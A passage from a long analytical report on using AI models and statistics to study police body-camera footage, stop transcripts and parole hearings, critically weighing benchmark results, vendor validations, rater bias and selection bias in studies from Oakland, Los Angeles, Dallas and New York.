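The correction helped in both Baltimore and Chicago, but it still failed for nearly half of the Baltimore keywords. The low figure for the human sample alone suggests that the sample was too small. Both methods give valid intervals only when the sample is large enough, and for a rare word even 5,000 messages may be too few. If officers say a word in one message out of 10,000, there is about a 60% chance that it will not occur in the human sample. The estimate and its margin of error are then both zero, which is wrong. A city that wants to track rare terms will probably have to pay for much more transcription than the theory seems to require.

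Better transcripts would also help. Senthil and Fokoué (2026), in *Enhancing Law-Enforcement Audio Transcription*, cut the error rate of a small version of Whisper on body-camera audio by a relative 40% while adjusting only 0.3% of its parameters. But when Molloy and colleagues trained Whisper on Baltimore's radio traffic, it still missed similar words.

### Visible events

People who watch body-camera footage can usually agree on whether an officer drew a gun, which is a simpler question than whether the officer was polite. In *EgoPolice*, Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues (2026) built a test of such questions from public body-camera videos, labelled second by second. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, 33 students annotated 185 hours of footage from three states and the District of Columbia, noting when an officer ran, handcuffed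 someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. Of the 12 models the researchers then tested, the best were right about 77% of the time on one-minute clips and the worst 11%.

The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5VL and Llama-VID, all from 2025 or earlier. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do. The researchers also did not test the specialised products that police departments buy.

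Errors on particular events matter more than the average. Even the best models had trouble recognising a drawn weapon, a rare event that an overseer would especially want to find. Jihoon Chung, one of the lead researchers, told Princeton Engineering that even 95% accuracy would not be good enough to deploy, but that depends on how the model is used. Suppose officers draw a weapon in 1% of clips, and a model has 95% recall and 95% specificity. Only 16% of its flags would be correct, so a person should check each one before "officer drew weapon" goes into a record. But a reviewer who watched only the flagged clips would see 6% of the footage and find 95% of the drawn weapons. That would cut review time 17-fold, well short of the hundredfold reduction that Olga Russakovsky, who led the research, thinks possible.

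From Weapons to Events gives more recent figures from a different, smaller test. The test uses 27 recordings, totalling 118 minutes, from 16 British forces, mostly obtained through news outlets. Four systems had to list events of 16 types, such as handcuffing or the use of a Taser, with start and end times. Three of them use general models released in 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni), and the fourth is the researchers' own combination of several models.

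An event counted as correct if the type was right and the times overlapped enough, meaning that the overlap was at least 30% of the total span the two intervals covered. If a system reports handcuffing from second 10 to second 20, and it really lasted from second 15 to second 25, the overlap is 5 seconds out of 15, or 33%, which passes. The study combines precision and recall into a single number, F1:

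F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers' own system scored 63%, Gemini 61%, Qwen 52% and Nemotron 50%. Scores fell to between 38% and 50% on recordings full of shouting or crowd noise. Recordings of use-of-force incidents and protests, where oversight matters most, often have this kind of noise, so the systems are likely to be least reliable on them.

The study separately used another AI model to check whether the recording supported each event that a system reported. The checking model found no adequate support for 14% of the events from the best system and 30% of those from the worst. These figures include duplicates and events with partial or uncertain support, as well as invented events. The checking model agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 events, but only 25 of those were unsupported, too few to show how often it accepts an unsupported event. Two AI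 models drafted the reference list of events and people then corrected it, so the list omits any events that the models and the people all missed.

A system can also report something true with more confidence than the footage justifies. *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from the camera maker Axon, improves video descriptions by having a model answer follow-up questions about the scene. In the paper's example, the first summary of a chase mentions only one officer. When asked about others, the model answers that sounds and brief glimpses "imply multiple officers". In the final description, the same cues "confirm" their presence. The added detail may well be right, but a reader of the description would not know that the model had inferred it.

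### Respect and fairness

There have been two notable tests of TrustStat's ratings of procedural justice. *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings*, a report by the National Policing Institute, gives the more favourable account. It compares the software with 66 human raters: 30 members of the community, 13 police supervisors, and 23 university staff and graduate students. They all watched the same 10 videos from Dallas and used a seven-point scale to answer 18 questions about each, such as whether the officer let the person speak without interrupting. The three groups' median totals ranged from 90.5 to 93.0, and TrustStat's median was 89.5. The institute found no statistically significant difference and concluded that the software's judgements were equivalent to people's.

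The comparison cannot support that conclusion. TrustStat's original scores ran from −0.02 to 0.26, so the analysts stretched them to cover the same range as the human scores, which by itself brings the medians closer together. They then used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether one group's scores tend to be higher than another's but ignores which video each score belongs to. If TrustStat had given the best officer the worst score and the worst officer the best, the result would have been the same. With only ten machine scores, the test also had too little statistical power to detect any but large differences.

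Mean human and machine scores were similar for most individual videos, which is some evidence in the software's favour, but they diverged on two in which the person was in distress. One showed an intoxicated person lying on the pavement and the other a mental health crisis. On the participation questions, which have a maximum total of 21, TrustStat gave the video of the intoxicated person 17.2, while each group of humans gave it about 11.4. The institute suggests that the software may be more sensitive than people to signs of involvement. A simpler explanation is that its language markers for participation include the number of questions asked, greetings and word count, all taken from the officer's speech. An officer who keeps questioning someone who doesn't answer could score well on these, even though the person hardly took part.

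The videos were also easy to rate, because the institute left out violence, heavy accents, noise, poor light, crowded scenes and all traffic stops to protect the raters and keep the recordings clear. The institute ran the evaluation, but the report's listed authors include both founders of Polis Solutions, which makes TrustStat, and two of its senior staff. The report acknowledges the narrow selection of videos and raters. The institute's notice for a conference session on *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* omits these limits and presents the result as proof of the tool's "accuracy and reliability". Polis's chief technology officer was one of the session's two speakers.

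The other test, reported in *Artificial intelligence in police research*, used TrustStat to rate footage that human coders had already analysed. The footage came from a randomised trial in Virginia Beach in which some officers received de-escalation training and others waited a year for it. The coders noted specific behaviours, while TrustStat gave broader ratings without information on who had been trained. The correlations between TrustStat's ratings and the coders' observations were modest.

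| What human coders noted | TrustStat: respect | TrustStat: calm | TrustStat: tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer tried to start a conversation | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Officer repeated commands | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.37 |
| Officer showed empathy | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The correlations are in the expected direction, since an officer who keeps repeating commands should score lower on calm. But even the strongest, −0.38, means the two measures share only about 14% of their variation. The study doesn't treat this as simple error, because the coders and the software were measuring different things. Human coding also contains mistakes, which lower any correlation. TrustStat's clarity rating, however, rose when officers gave more commands and fell when coders noted empathy, so it seems to capture directness or authority. A supervisor who took it as a measure of good communication could end up rewarding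 officers for issuing orders.

The coders found that trained officers were more likely to start a personal conversation and less likely to repeat commands, with weaker evidence that they showed more empathy. TrustStat detected none of these changes, but it did rate trained officers higher on respect, calm and tone. It is encouraging that both methods indicated the training worked, but they agreed only on that one question, and for different reasons. A department that relied on TrustStat would have learned that the training helped, but not what officers now did differently.

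Polis also designed the training. If the training teaches officers to speak in a way Polis considers respectful, and the software gives high scores to that way of speaking, scores could rise more than the public's experience improves. Human ratings of respect and calm could test this, but the original coders recorded neither. Outsiders also can't inspect the scoring, because Polis declined to explain it, citing trade secrets. The researchers recommend using such tools only for a first pass.

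### Whose judgement counts as the truth

Validation against human raters assumes that the choice of raters makes little difference. In *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with footage from a random sample of about 1,000 Los Angeles traffic stops. They recruited people with police experience, people with a history of arrest or imprisonment, and residents with neither. The raters scored the respect shown by officers and drivers from 1 to 5 and explained their scores.

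A rater's group was the only personal characteristic that significantly predicted the scores, while age, gender and race did not. Raters with police experience and raters who had been arrested or imprisoned both scored officers about half a point higher than other residents did. Those with police experience also scored drivers 0.8 points higher. The researchers note that these results run against the intuition that an adversarial experience makes people judge the other side more harshly.

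The surprising result for people with a history of arrest or imprisonment comes from only two raters, and the police group had only five. Those two people may be generous scorers, so the study is weak evidence of how formerly imprisoned people in general view the police. It does show that the choice of raters can shift the standard by half a point on a five-point scale. In Dallas the three groups had almost the same medians, but comparing medians would not show whether they ranked the videos differently.

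Disagreement does the most harm when raters value different behaviour. If former officers add half a point to every stop, the ranking of stops stays the same, and a city can still tell whether respect is rising. If they admire a brisk, formal manner that other residents find cold, the ranking changes, and training could raise one group's ratings while lowering the other's. The Los Angeles researchers report from their interviews and survey that people hold conflicting preferences about the same behaviour. But the group differences in their ratings are averages, which can't show whether one group is more lenient overall or has a different idea of respect.

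The researchers respond by predicting each group's ratings separately. After training, their model's average error for officers' respect was 0.35 points for the two raters with a history of arrest or imprisonment, 0.57 for other residents and 0.74 for those with police experience. Part of the difference may arise because a model can learn the habits of two people more easily than those of twenty. Even so, a single accuracy figure would have hidden that the model's error was about twice as large for some raters as for others. A product such as TrustStat, which gives one score per quality, has to adopt somebody's standard. Its developers trained it on ratings by academics and by current or former police officers, so members of the public had little say in what the product scores as respectful.

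Courts have the authority to settle whether a search was lawful, although judges who reviewed New York footage also disagreed with each other. There is no recognised authority on whether an officer was respectful. Procedural justice theory concerns how people judge the authorities that deal with them, which is a reason to ask the person who was stopped, but neither the Dallas nor the Los Angeles study did so. The National Policing Institute suggests surveying people after encounters and comparing their answers with the software's ratings, which would be a better test than another panel of observers.

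### When a weak score is enough

People often defend modest correlations as high enough for comparing groups, even if they are too low for judging individuals, and simple statistics largely support this. Suppose that training improves officers' true respect by half a standard deviation (the typical spread between encounters). The table shows the results for scores of different validity, meaning the correlation between the score and true respect. It assumes bell-shaped distributions, independent encounters, and errors unrelated to who received the training.

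| Correlation with true respect | Improvement visible in the score (standard deviations) | Encounters needed per group | Chance of ranking two encounters correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 63 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 98 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 390 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,570 | 56% |

The third column gives the number of encounters needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With a correlation of 0.4, a trial needs about six times as many encounters as with a perfect measure, but scoring them by software is inexpensive. When the software compares two single encounters, however, it picks the more respectful one only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so no department should discipline an officer on the basis of such a comparison.

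The defence fails when errors differ between the groups, because a weak score shrinks real differences but not bias. With a correlation of 0.4, the half-point improvement in the table appears as 0.2. If the software also scores one group's way of speaking 0.2 standard deviations too low, the bias can hide the improvement completely. With a correlation of 0.8, the same bias would hide only half of it. An analyst using a weaker score therefore needs to be more certain that any bias is the same for both groups.

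Randomised trials come closest to this condition, because random assignment spreads accents, noisy streets and difficult calls evenly between trained and untrained officers. The main remaining risk is that the training itself changes the software's errors, as it might in Virginia Beach. Comparisons between neighbourhoods or races lack this protection. TrustStat, for example, interprets all speech, including local slang, by the norms of standard American English, so a difference in scores between two precincts could partly reflect how people talk there.

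The same problem affects ratings of individual officers. An officer's yearly average covers hundreds of encounters, so a correlation too weak to judge one encounter by may be adequate for the average. But comparing two officers' averages means comparing two groups of encounters, which is fair only if the software makes similar errors on both.

Human ratings of a random sample from each group can reveal such a bias, provided that the raters don't share it. In Los Angeles, officers whom raters perceived as having a foreign accent scored 1.4 points lower for respect, after adjustment for other characteristics. Those officers may have spoken less respectfully, or the raters may have been reacting to the accent. If it was the accent, software trained on these ratings would learn the same prejudice, and its biased scores would look accurate in a validation study that used the same raters.

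## Archive studies: patterns found in past recordings

When Oakland police officers stopped drivers in April 2014, they knew their body cameras were running but had no reason to expect that software would count their apologies. This makes the footage better evidence, because the officers were probably not apologising to improve a score. Once officers know that apologies are scored, Goodhart's law applies, and an analyst learns less from the same words.

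Archived footage also lets researchers study how officers talk without being there. Before body cameras, they had to ride along, which may have changed how the officers talked. Researchers can also return to the footage with questions that nobody had in mind when it was recorded. But nobody randomly assigned drivers to officers, so an archive is much better at showing that two groups were treated differently than at showing why.

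### Respect in 981 Oakland stops

Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2017), in *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect*, asked whether Oakland officers spoke as respectfully to Black drivers as to white ones. They analysed 981 of the 1,440 stops of Black and white drivers in one month, 682 of them involving Black drivers. Professional transcribers wrote out the 183 hours of footage and marked who was speaking, which avoided the machine transcription errors described earlier. After removing what officers said to dispatchers and to each other, the team had 36,738 utterances, or turns of speech, by 245 officers.

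First, seventy participants rated a small sample of 414 utterances. They read each one with what the driver had said just before, and did not know the driver's race. At least ten people scored each utterance from 1 to 4 for how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial it was. Utterances to Black drivers scored 0.23 points lower for respect (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.34), and lower on the other four qualities too. Because the five ratings overlap, the researchers statistically condensed them into two, which they called Respect and Formality. Only Respect differed by race, so the gap isn't simply due to officers being more casual with Black drivers.

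The team then built a model to predict the ratings from features of the wording. Apologies, thanks, reassurance ("no problem") and concern for safety ("drive safe") raise the Respect score. Informal titles ("my man"), commands to keep hands on the wheel and stumbles ("that- that's") lower it. Stumbling is an odd sign of disrespect, but the findings held when the researchers left such features out.

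The model's error was about the same as a typical rater's when compared with the other raters. This is a modest standard, since one person's opinion of one sentence is noisy. The features explained about 26% of the variation in the Respect ratings, a correlation of roughly 0.5. By the arithmetic in the previous section, a correlation of that size is good enough for comparing large groups of utterances but poor for judging any one of them.

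Across the whole archive, the model scored utterances to white drivers higher for Respect than utterances to Black drivers. The regression coefficient was 0.05 on a standardised scale (0.03 to 0.08), after adjustment for the driver's age and gender, the officer's race, whether there was a search, and how the stop ended. Voigt and colleagues also compared the extremes. White drivers were 57% more likely to hear an utterance from the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61% more likely to hear one from the least respectful tenth. If white drivers heard 30% of all utterances, matching their share of the stops, then about 13.4% of what officers said to them was in the most respectful tenth, against 8.5% for Black drivers, so most of what the two groups heard was similar.

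The researchers tested several innocent explanations for the gap. Oakland officers rated the severity of the offence in 869 stops, and adding those ratings barely changed the result. Leaving out every stop with a search or an arrest also barely changed it. Local crime rates made no significant difference to respect. The gap did not come from a few extreme officers either, since the individual gaps among the 90 who had stopped both Black and white drivers formed a roughly bell-shaped curve. Controlling for searches may hide part of the problem, because if an officer's attitude to a driver leads to a search, adjusting for the search removes some of the effect of that attitude.

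Drivers may have caused some of the gap. But it was already there in the first 5% of the encounter, before most drivers had said much, and human raters saw it even though they could read the driver's preceding words. The gap widened as stops went on, which might reflect drivers' reactions as well as officers' habits. Voigt and colleagues say the causes are less clear than the disparity. One member of the team, Jennifer Eberhardt, was also advising on Oakland's court-supervised police reforms. The team released its code and anonymised data so that sceptics could rerun the analysis.

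### An officer's first 45 words

Rho, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *Escalated police stops of Black men are linguistically and psychologically distinct*, looked for signs of how a stop would end. They studied a month of stops of Black drivers in a medium-sized American city and called a stop "escalated" if it ended in a search, handcuffing or arrest, as 81 of 577 did. Fewer than 1% of the white drivers stopped that month had escalated stops, too few to compare, so the study can't show whether the signs it found are specific to Black drivers.

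The analysis covers only the first 45 words the officer spoke to the driver, which took about 27 seconds. The researchers dropped nine stops in which the officer revealed the outcome within those words, for example by saying "I'm going to conduct a search". Two assistants who didn't know how the stops ended counted six kinds of speech act, including greetings, requests for documents, orders and reasons for the stop.

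Officers opened with an order in 22% of escalated stops and 8% of the others. They gave no reason in 38% of escalated stops and 15% of the others. In a regression that also included the driver's and officer's gender, the officer's race and local crime, each additional order was associated with 29% higher odds of escalation, and each reason given with about half the odds. The association with the driver's gender was much larger, with men's odds of escalation 4.7 times women's.

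A language model given the same 45 words classified unseen stops correctly 71% of the time. The test set contained equal numbers of escalated and ordinary stops, so guessing would have scored 50%. Only 14% of the stops escalated, so if the model has 71% recall and 71% specificity, only 28% of its warnings would be right on a normal month's footage. "Predicts escalation" fairly describes the statistical pattern, but a supervisor could not rely on the model's warnings during a live stop.

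To find out whether people notice the pattern, the researchers played clips of these openings, with the drivers' voices masked, to 188 Black men from across the United States. After hearing an order and no reason, listeners expected a search, handcuffing or arrest 85% of the time, compared with 37% after a reason and no order. They were at least somewhat worried about force 81% and 47% of the time, respectively, although none of the stops involved force. Officers probably also gave orders in a harsher voice, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

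The data don't establish that explaining a stop makes it calmer. An officer who has already decided to search the car may skip the explanation and start giving orders. In that case the order results from the decision, and rewording it would change nothing. Rho and colleagues argue against the simplest versions of this objection. Officers had recorded 94% of the stops as traffic violations, and the differences remained after adjustment for the recorded legal basis. The researchers also found no driver who refused an order or a question in the opening of an escalated stop. But they concede that an officer can use a broken tail light as a pretext for investigating someone, and that nobody can recover the full motive from the footage. To test whether the explanation itself makes a difference, a department would have to get some officers, chosen at random, to state the reason for the stop first.

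### Before and after a training course

After the 2017 findings, Oakland's police department added a module to a four-hour course, recommending five habits for respectful traffic stops, though it did not do so as a clean experiment. According to Scientific American's *AI Analysis of Body Camera Videos Offers a Data-Driven Approach*, the researchers used their model to pick out real exchanges that were especially respectful or disrespectful, because officers would recognise their own language. *Leveraging body-worn camera footage to assess the effects of training* (Camp, Voigt and colleagues, 2024) compared 313 stops from the four weeks before each officer's course with 302 from the four weeks after.

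The average number of recommended habits per stop rose from about 3.0 to 3.4. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means no change, and 1.81 means the odds of an officer using that habit were 81% higher after training.

| Recommended habit | Odds ratio after training | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Express concern for the driver's safety | 1.81 | 1.13 to 2.90 |
| State the reason for the stop | 1.60 | 0.98 to 2.60 |
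| Reassure the driver | 1.47 | 1.02 to 2.13 |
| Greet the driver | 1.16 | 0.73 to 1.84 |
| Use only formal titles | 1.06 | 0.69 to 1.64 |

Officers already greeted drivers in more than 80% of stops, so there was little room for improvement there. Among stops of Black drivers alone, the overall improvement was statistically significant. The study found no sign that white drivers benefited more, but only 15% of the stops involved white drivers, so it could easily have missed a difference.

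The timing offers some evidence that the training caused the improvement. The department ran 41 sessions over several months, so one news story or one new order from the chief could not easily explain a change that followed each officer's own training date. The department also assigned officers to sessions at random, but because of cancellations and rescheduling, only 36% attended their assigned session. A bigger problem is that the stops before and after training came largely from different officers, with 68 of the 122 appearing in only one of the two periods. When the researchers compared officers only with themselves, the improvement was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). Camp and colleagues accept that they can't determine the training's effect on the average officer from their data.

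The study is also somewhat circular. The five habits came from the earlier research on Oakland's footage, and the software detected three of them using word lists from that research. The study therefore shows that officers used more of the phrases they had been taught, but not that drivers felt better treated. One result goes a little beyond this, because the researchers went back to the transcripts and found that the odds of officers inviting questions, which was not among the five tips, had risen by 65%.

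Officers did not know that anyone was analysing these stops. However, those who had taken the course were slightly more aware than officers in the 2014 footage that researchers could study their language this way, because the course presented the earlier analysis of their body-camera recordings.

The course also exposed a weakness in the original measure. After training, officers seemed to use informal titles more often with Black drivers, and some said they saw words like "bro" as a way to build rapport. The 2017 model counts such words as disrespectful, as its human raters did. If Black drivers hear "bro" as friendly, part of the measured racial gap comes from misclassifying the word. That can't explain the whole gap, because white drivers also heard more reassurance, more concern for their safety, and more of several other things whose meaning is harder to dispute.

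### Everyday respect in Los Angeles

The Everyday Respect project in Los Angeles began by asking residents what they wanted from a traffic stop. *Community-Informed AI Models for Police Accountability* (Graham, Alcocer and colleagues, 2024, updated April 2026) describes how the answers shaped what the project measures. Respondents of every race wanted respect and described it similarly, but in interviews they gave different reasons for wanting it. Black and Latino interviewees tended to see respect as a sign that the stop would not turn violent, while white interviewees worried more about an expensive ticket. Non-white residents also complained of questions implying that they didn't belong in the neighbourhood. The project's annotators therefore label such questions, along with how officers ask for consent to search and how afraid each person seems at the start, middle and end of the stop.

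The project's publications so far are mainly about measurement. The previous section described how ratings of respect varied with the raters' backgrounds. Graham and colleagues measured how much ratings depend on the individual rater, using 295 videos that two or three people had each rated. For subjective judgements such as respect and danger, differences between raters sometimes accounted for at least as much variation as differences between videos. For plainer questions, such as whether officers searched anyone, the choice of rater made little difference.

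Harsh raters do limited damage to the Oakland findings, because they lower the scores for both groups of drivers and leave the gap about the same. Differences in taste, as with "bro", do more harm. The Los Angeles team handles them by predicting ratings separately for each group of raters, but this is expensive. Annotators' wages for about 1,000 stops came to roughly $600,000, or $600 a stop.

The footage runs from September 2021 to September 2022. In March 2022, the department adopted a new policy on pretextual stops, in which officers use a minor violation as a reason to investigate something else. The archive could therefore support a before-and-after comparison of the policy, as well as of a training course, and the annotators label the information this would require. Access is also an obstacle. The team had a mandate from the city's police commission and the cooperation of the department's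 leaders, but Graham and colleagues warn that other researchers may find that the agency can veto their study.

### Five million pages of parole hearings

Software can also analyse hearing transcripts to study the people who run the hearings. *The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2022) notes that most machine learning in criminal law predicts the behaviour of defendants and prisoners, and proposes using it to study the decision-makers instead. In this method, "reconnaissance" looks for patterns across a whole system, and "reconsideration" finds individual cases that may deserve a second look.

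Hong (2023), in *Project Recon*, applied this to 35,105 transcripts, about five million pages, of California hearings for people serving life sentences. Comparing similar cases requires facts about each one, such as when the prisoner last broke a prison rule, and these may come up anywhere in the hearing. The software first finds the passages likely to contain a fact, then uses a language model to extract it. People labelled 688 transcripts by hand. Hong tested the extraction separately for each kind of fact and dropped the kinds that were too unreliable to use.

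Even random extraction errors can produce a false finding if they affect a control variable. Suppose a parole board grants release to 40% of prisoners with clean records and 10% of those with poor ones, regardless of who their lawyers are. Among prisoners who hire a lawyer, 80% have clean records, compared with 40% of those with a lawyer appointed by the state. If the software misreads one record in five at random, then among prisoners whose records it labels clean, 38% of those with hired lawyers get parole, compared with 32% of the others. An analyst who adjusted for the labelled record would wrongly conclude that hiring a lawyer helps. One of Hong's checks is relevant here because it repeats the main regression using only the 688 hand-labelled transcripts.

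Hong found that commissioners, the officials who decide these cases, varied widely in how often they granted parole, and that which commissioner a prisoner was assigned significantly affected the outcome. Hong also found racial disparities in the quality of prisoners' legal representation and in how much of a voice they had in the hearing. Both representation and voice predicted the decision after adjustment for the facts of the case.

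The finding about commissioners is the easiest to interpret as causal. If scheduling is unrelated to the merits of the cases, commissioners should see similar mixes of cases, and persistent differences in their grant rates must come from the commissioners. The finding about lawyers is harder to interpret. Good lawyers may win more cases, or they may take on prisoners who were likely to succeed anyway, and a family that can pay for a lawyer may also be able to offer the prisoner a home. The transcripts don't record everything that distinguishes these prisoners, nor do they include the commissioners' private deliberations.

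The researchers had to sue for some of the public records they needed. Suing is slower than working with cooperative police, as researchers did in Los Angeles, but it leaves the institution with less influence over what researchers study.

### Drivers whom nobody stopped

All the traffic studies share a limitation that better transcripts or models won't remove. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows that if race affects whom officers stop, a comparison of the people in police records can understate discrimination or hide it. The earlier table on the use of force illustrated this with rates, and the invented figures below show how respect scores can mislead in the same way.

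| | White drivers | Black drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for speeding | 100 | 100 |
| Average respect in those stops (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Stops for a trivial fault | 0 | 50 |
| Average respect in those stops | – | 3.4 |
| Average respect in all recorded stops | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In this example, officers ignore trivial faults in white drivers' cars but make 50 extra stops of Black drivers for them. They are also less respectful to Black drivers in comparable stops. Because the extra stops are relaxed and end in a warning, the two groups' averages are equal and an analyst finds no disparity. If the extra stops were instead tense, with an average of 2.4, the overall average for Black drivers would be about 2.7, and the gap would look larger than it is in comparable stops.

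Real records don't identify the extra stops, so Knox and colleagues calculate a range instead of a single answer. The analyst assumes what share of the stops would not have happened if the person had been white, then works out the results if those stops had the best or the worst outcomes. The range depends heavily on the assumed share, which the article set at 0.32 for Black civilians based on a separate analysis. A corrigendum later corrected some of the published estimates.

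Critics reply that this demands too much. They argue that an analyst studying how officers treat the people they stop does not need to know about everyone they let pass, as long as the Black and white drivers in recorded stops are comparable after adjusting for what the records contain. This assumption is called subset ignorability. It would hold in the table above if the records gave the reason for each stop, because the analyst could then compare speeding stops only with each other and recover the true gap of 0.2.

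A rejoinder, *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, offers a proof that subset ignorability can hold only if the bias from selecting on the decision to stop exactly cancels the bias from differences that the records omit. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the biases were large, but rich records can make both small, so that little has to cancel. Body-camera footage is much richer than a stop form, and the Oakland team's adjustment for the severity of the offence is the kind of comparison the critics have in mind. The footage still can't show what a white driver would have had to do to get stopped. The Oakland result is therefore best read as a finding about how officers spoke to the people they stopped, and the total effect of race on drivers' dealings with the police could be larger.

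The recent study *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* tries to estimate who is missing from arrest data by using differences in how readily officers make arrests. If an officer arrests nearly everyone eligible, those arrests reflect the whole pool of potential arrestees, while a more selective officer's arrests reflect only part of it. By comparing officers in Chicago and Seattle, the researchers estimate that Black civilians were about 49% of potential arrestees but 56% of actual ones. Correcting for this difference doubled their measure of the racial disparity in force. The method needs officers who work among similar people, so it suits large departments with many officers on the same beats.

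### From group patterns to single decisions

Archives are most useful for finding differences too slight to notice in a single encounter. A driver who hears no reassurance can't know whether the officer ever reassures anyone. It took tens of thousands of utterances to show that officers reassured some drivers less often than others, a difference no complaint system would have detected.

The same gap could come from dislike, habit, or an officer's expectation that a driver will be hostile, and the transcripts might be identical in each case. A department may not need to know the cause to change its training, but a court deciding whether an officer discriminated on purpose would. The studies also miss some encounters. The Oakland respect study left out 459 of that month's stops of Black and white drivers. The training study excluded stops in Spanish and stops where the recording began after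 the officer had approached the driver. No archive contains encounters where the officer left the camera off.

Strong evidence that an institution decides badly may not identify any particular bad decision. If two parole commissioners receive cases at random, and one grants parole in 15% of hearings and the other in 35%, at least one prisoner in five would get a different result from the other commissioner. That is a serious finding about the board, but it doesn't show which prisoners those are or which commissioner is closer to being right.

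## A court-approved test on New York police footage

The federal court that oversees police reform in New York needs to know how often officers detain people unlawfully or without reporting it, and which recordings show them doing so. In 2021 it approved two studies of body-camera footage. In the first, retired judges watched the videos. In the second, a Stanford-affiliated team trained software on decisions by those judges and the staff of the court's monitor. The monitor, Denerstein, filed the Stanford study in April 2026.

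Both studies stem from *Floyd v. City of New York*, the 2013 case that led to the monitor's appointment. The court ruled that the police had violated the Fourth Amendment by stopping people without reasonable suspicion, and the Fourteenth by targeting racial groups. *Special anti-crime NYPD units fail to meet goals* (DeStefano, 2026) reports that stops have fallen from about 685,000 in 2011 to about 30,000 a year, while the share involving minorities has stayed at around 80%. Official counts like these leave out stops that officers don't report.

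### Four levels of encounter

In *People v. De Bour* (1976), New York's highest court divided police encounters into four levels.

| Level | What the officer may do | What the officer needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask for information | An objective, credible reason |
| 2 | Ask accusatory questions, or ask for consent to search | Founded suspicion of crime |
| 3 | Stop and detain the person | Reasonable suspicion of crime |
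| 4 | Arrest the person or issue a summons | Probable cause |

An encounter reaches Level 3 when a reasonable person would not feel free to leave. The officer must then file a stop report, which a supervisor reviews. For Levels 1 and 2, the officer mostly labels the video. If an officer detains someone but labels the video "Level 2", the supervisor therefore has no stop report to review. The court wants to find these undocumented stops.

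### What the retired judges found

The monitor filed the judges' findings as *CUNY ISLG Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk* (Denerstein, 2025). Kathleen Doherty and Annie Chen of the City University of New York drew random samples from 1.5 million videos that officers recorded in two months of 2022. Research assistants removed car stops, incomplete recordings and other unsuitable cases, which left 2,133 encounters, including 622 that officers had labelled Level 1 or 2. Two of the twelve retired judges reviewed each encounter, and a third reviewed it if they disagreed.

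The judges found an undocumented stop in 3% of the low-level encounters. Other published rates are much higher, mostly because they use different denominators.

| Measure | Rate | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and 2 encounters that included an undocumented stop, 2022 | 3% | Retired judges |
| Level 2 videos that showed an undocumented stop, 2022–2024 | 18.7% | Monitor's team |
| People stopped without a report, in encounters where officers had labelled or reported a stop, 2022 | 23% | Retired judges |
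| Stops in the monitor's video audits that had no report, 2024 | 41% | Monitor's team |

The first two rates are shares of low-level encounters or videos, and the last two are shares of stops. The 18.7% covers only Level 2 encounters, where officers may already ask accusatory questions, so it is unsurprising that more of them turn into detentions.

Officers had about 200,000 low-level encounters in those two months, so a 3% rate would mean about 6,000 stops, or about 3,700 if the rate applies only to the kinds of encounter that passed the screening. Over the same period, officers labelled or reported stops in only 3,398 encounters. They may therefore have mislabelled more stops as low-level encounters than they recorded as stops. But the 3% rate is based on only about 19 of 622 encounters, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 5%.

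The judges considered 72% of stops in their main sample constitutional and 19% unconstitutional. For the rest, they could not agree or had too little information. When officers acted on their own observations, 46% of stops were unconstitutional, compared with 11% when they were responding to a call or a witness. Supervisors found that officers lacked reasonable suspicion in 1% of reported stops, while the judges found this in 10%.

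The judges also disagreed fairly often, so a third judge had to review 8% of the people in low-level encounters and 25% of those in the main stop sample. A model trained on their decisions learns a majority opinion, and some of its apparent errors will be in cases where experts also disagree.

### Training software on the judges' decisions

The Stanford team used 1,702 encounters from the judges' study and 1,156 Level 2 videos from the monitor's audits, 216 of which showed an undocumented stop. The software received only a transcript of each encounter and had to predict what the experts had decided after watching the video. For a separate analysis, the team used a third sample of 1,770 encounters in which officers asked for consent to search.

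The team compared the two kinds of trained model described earlier, one based on counts of words and short phrases and the other a pre-trained language model fine-tuned on the same examples. They trained each model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating the process five times. The team balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Task | Word counts | Best fine-tuned language model |
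|---|---|---|
| Tell correctly documented stops from low-level encounters | 91.0% | 88.9% |
| Find undocumented stops among Level 2 videos | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| Tell stops from low-level encounters, both samples | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| Tell unconstitutional stops from constitutional ones | 71.6% | 70.2% |

The 91% accuracy is the least useful of these results for oversight, because officers had already labelled those encounters correctly. A monitor faces the second task, where the models were 73% accurate and guessing scores 50%. Stanford Law School's summary, *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2026), overstates that result when it says the models can "reliably distinguish" the levels of encounter.

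The two language models in the table, DistilBERT and ModernBERT, are small and had fewer than 3,000 examples to learn from. The team kept all the data on its own encrypted computers and did not test a large general-purpose model. The table therefore does not show that counting words is as good as modern AI.

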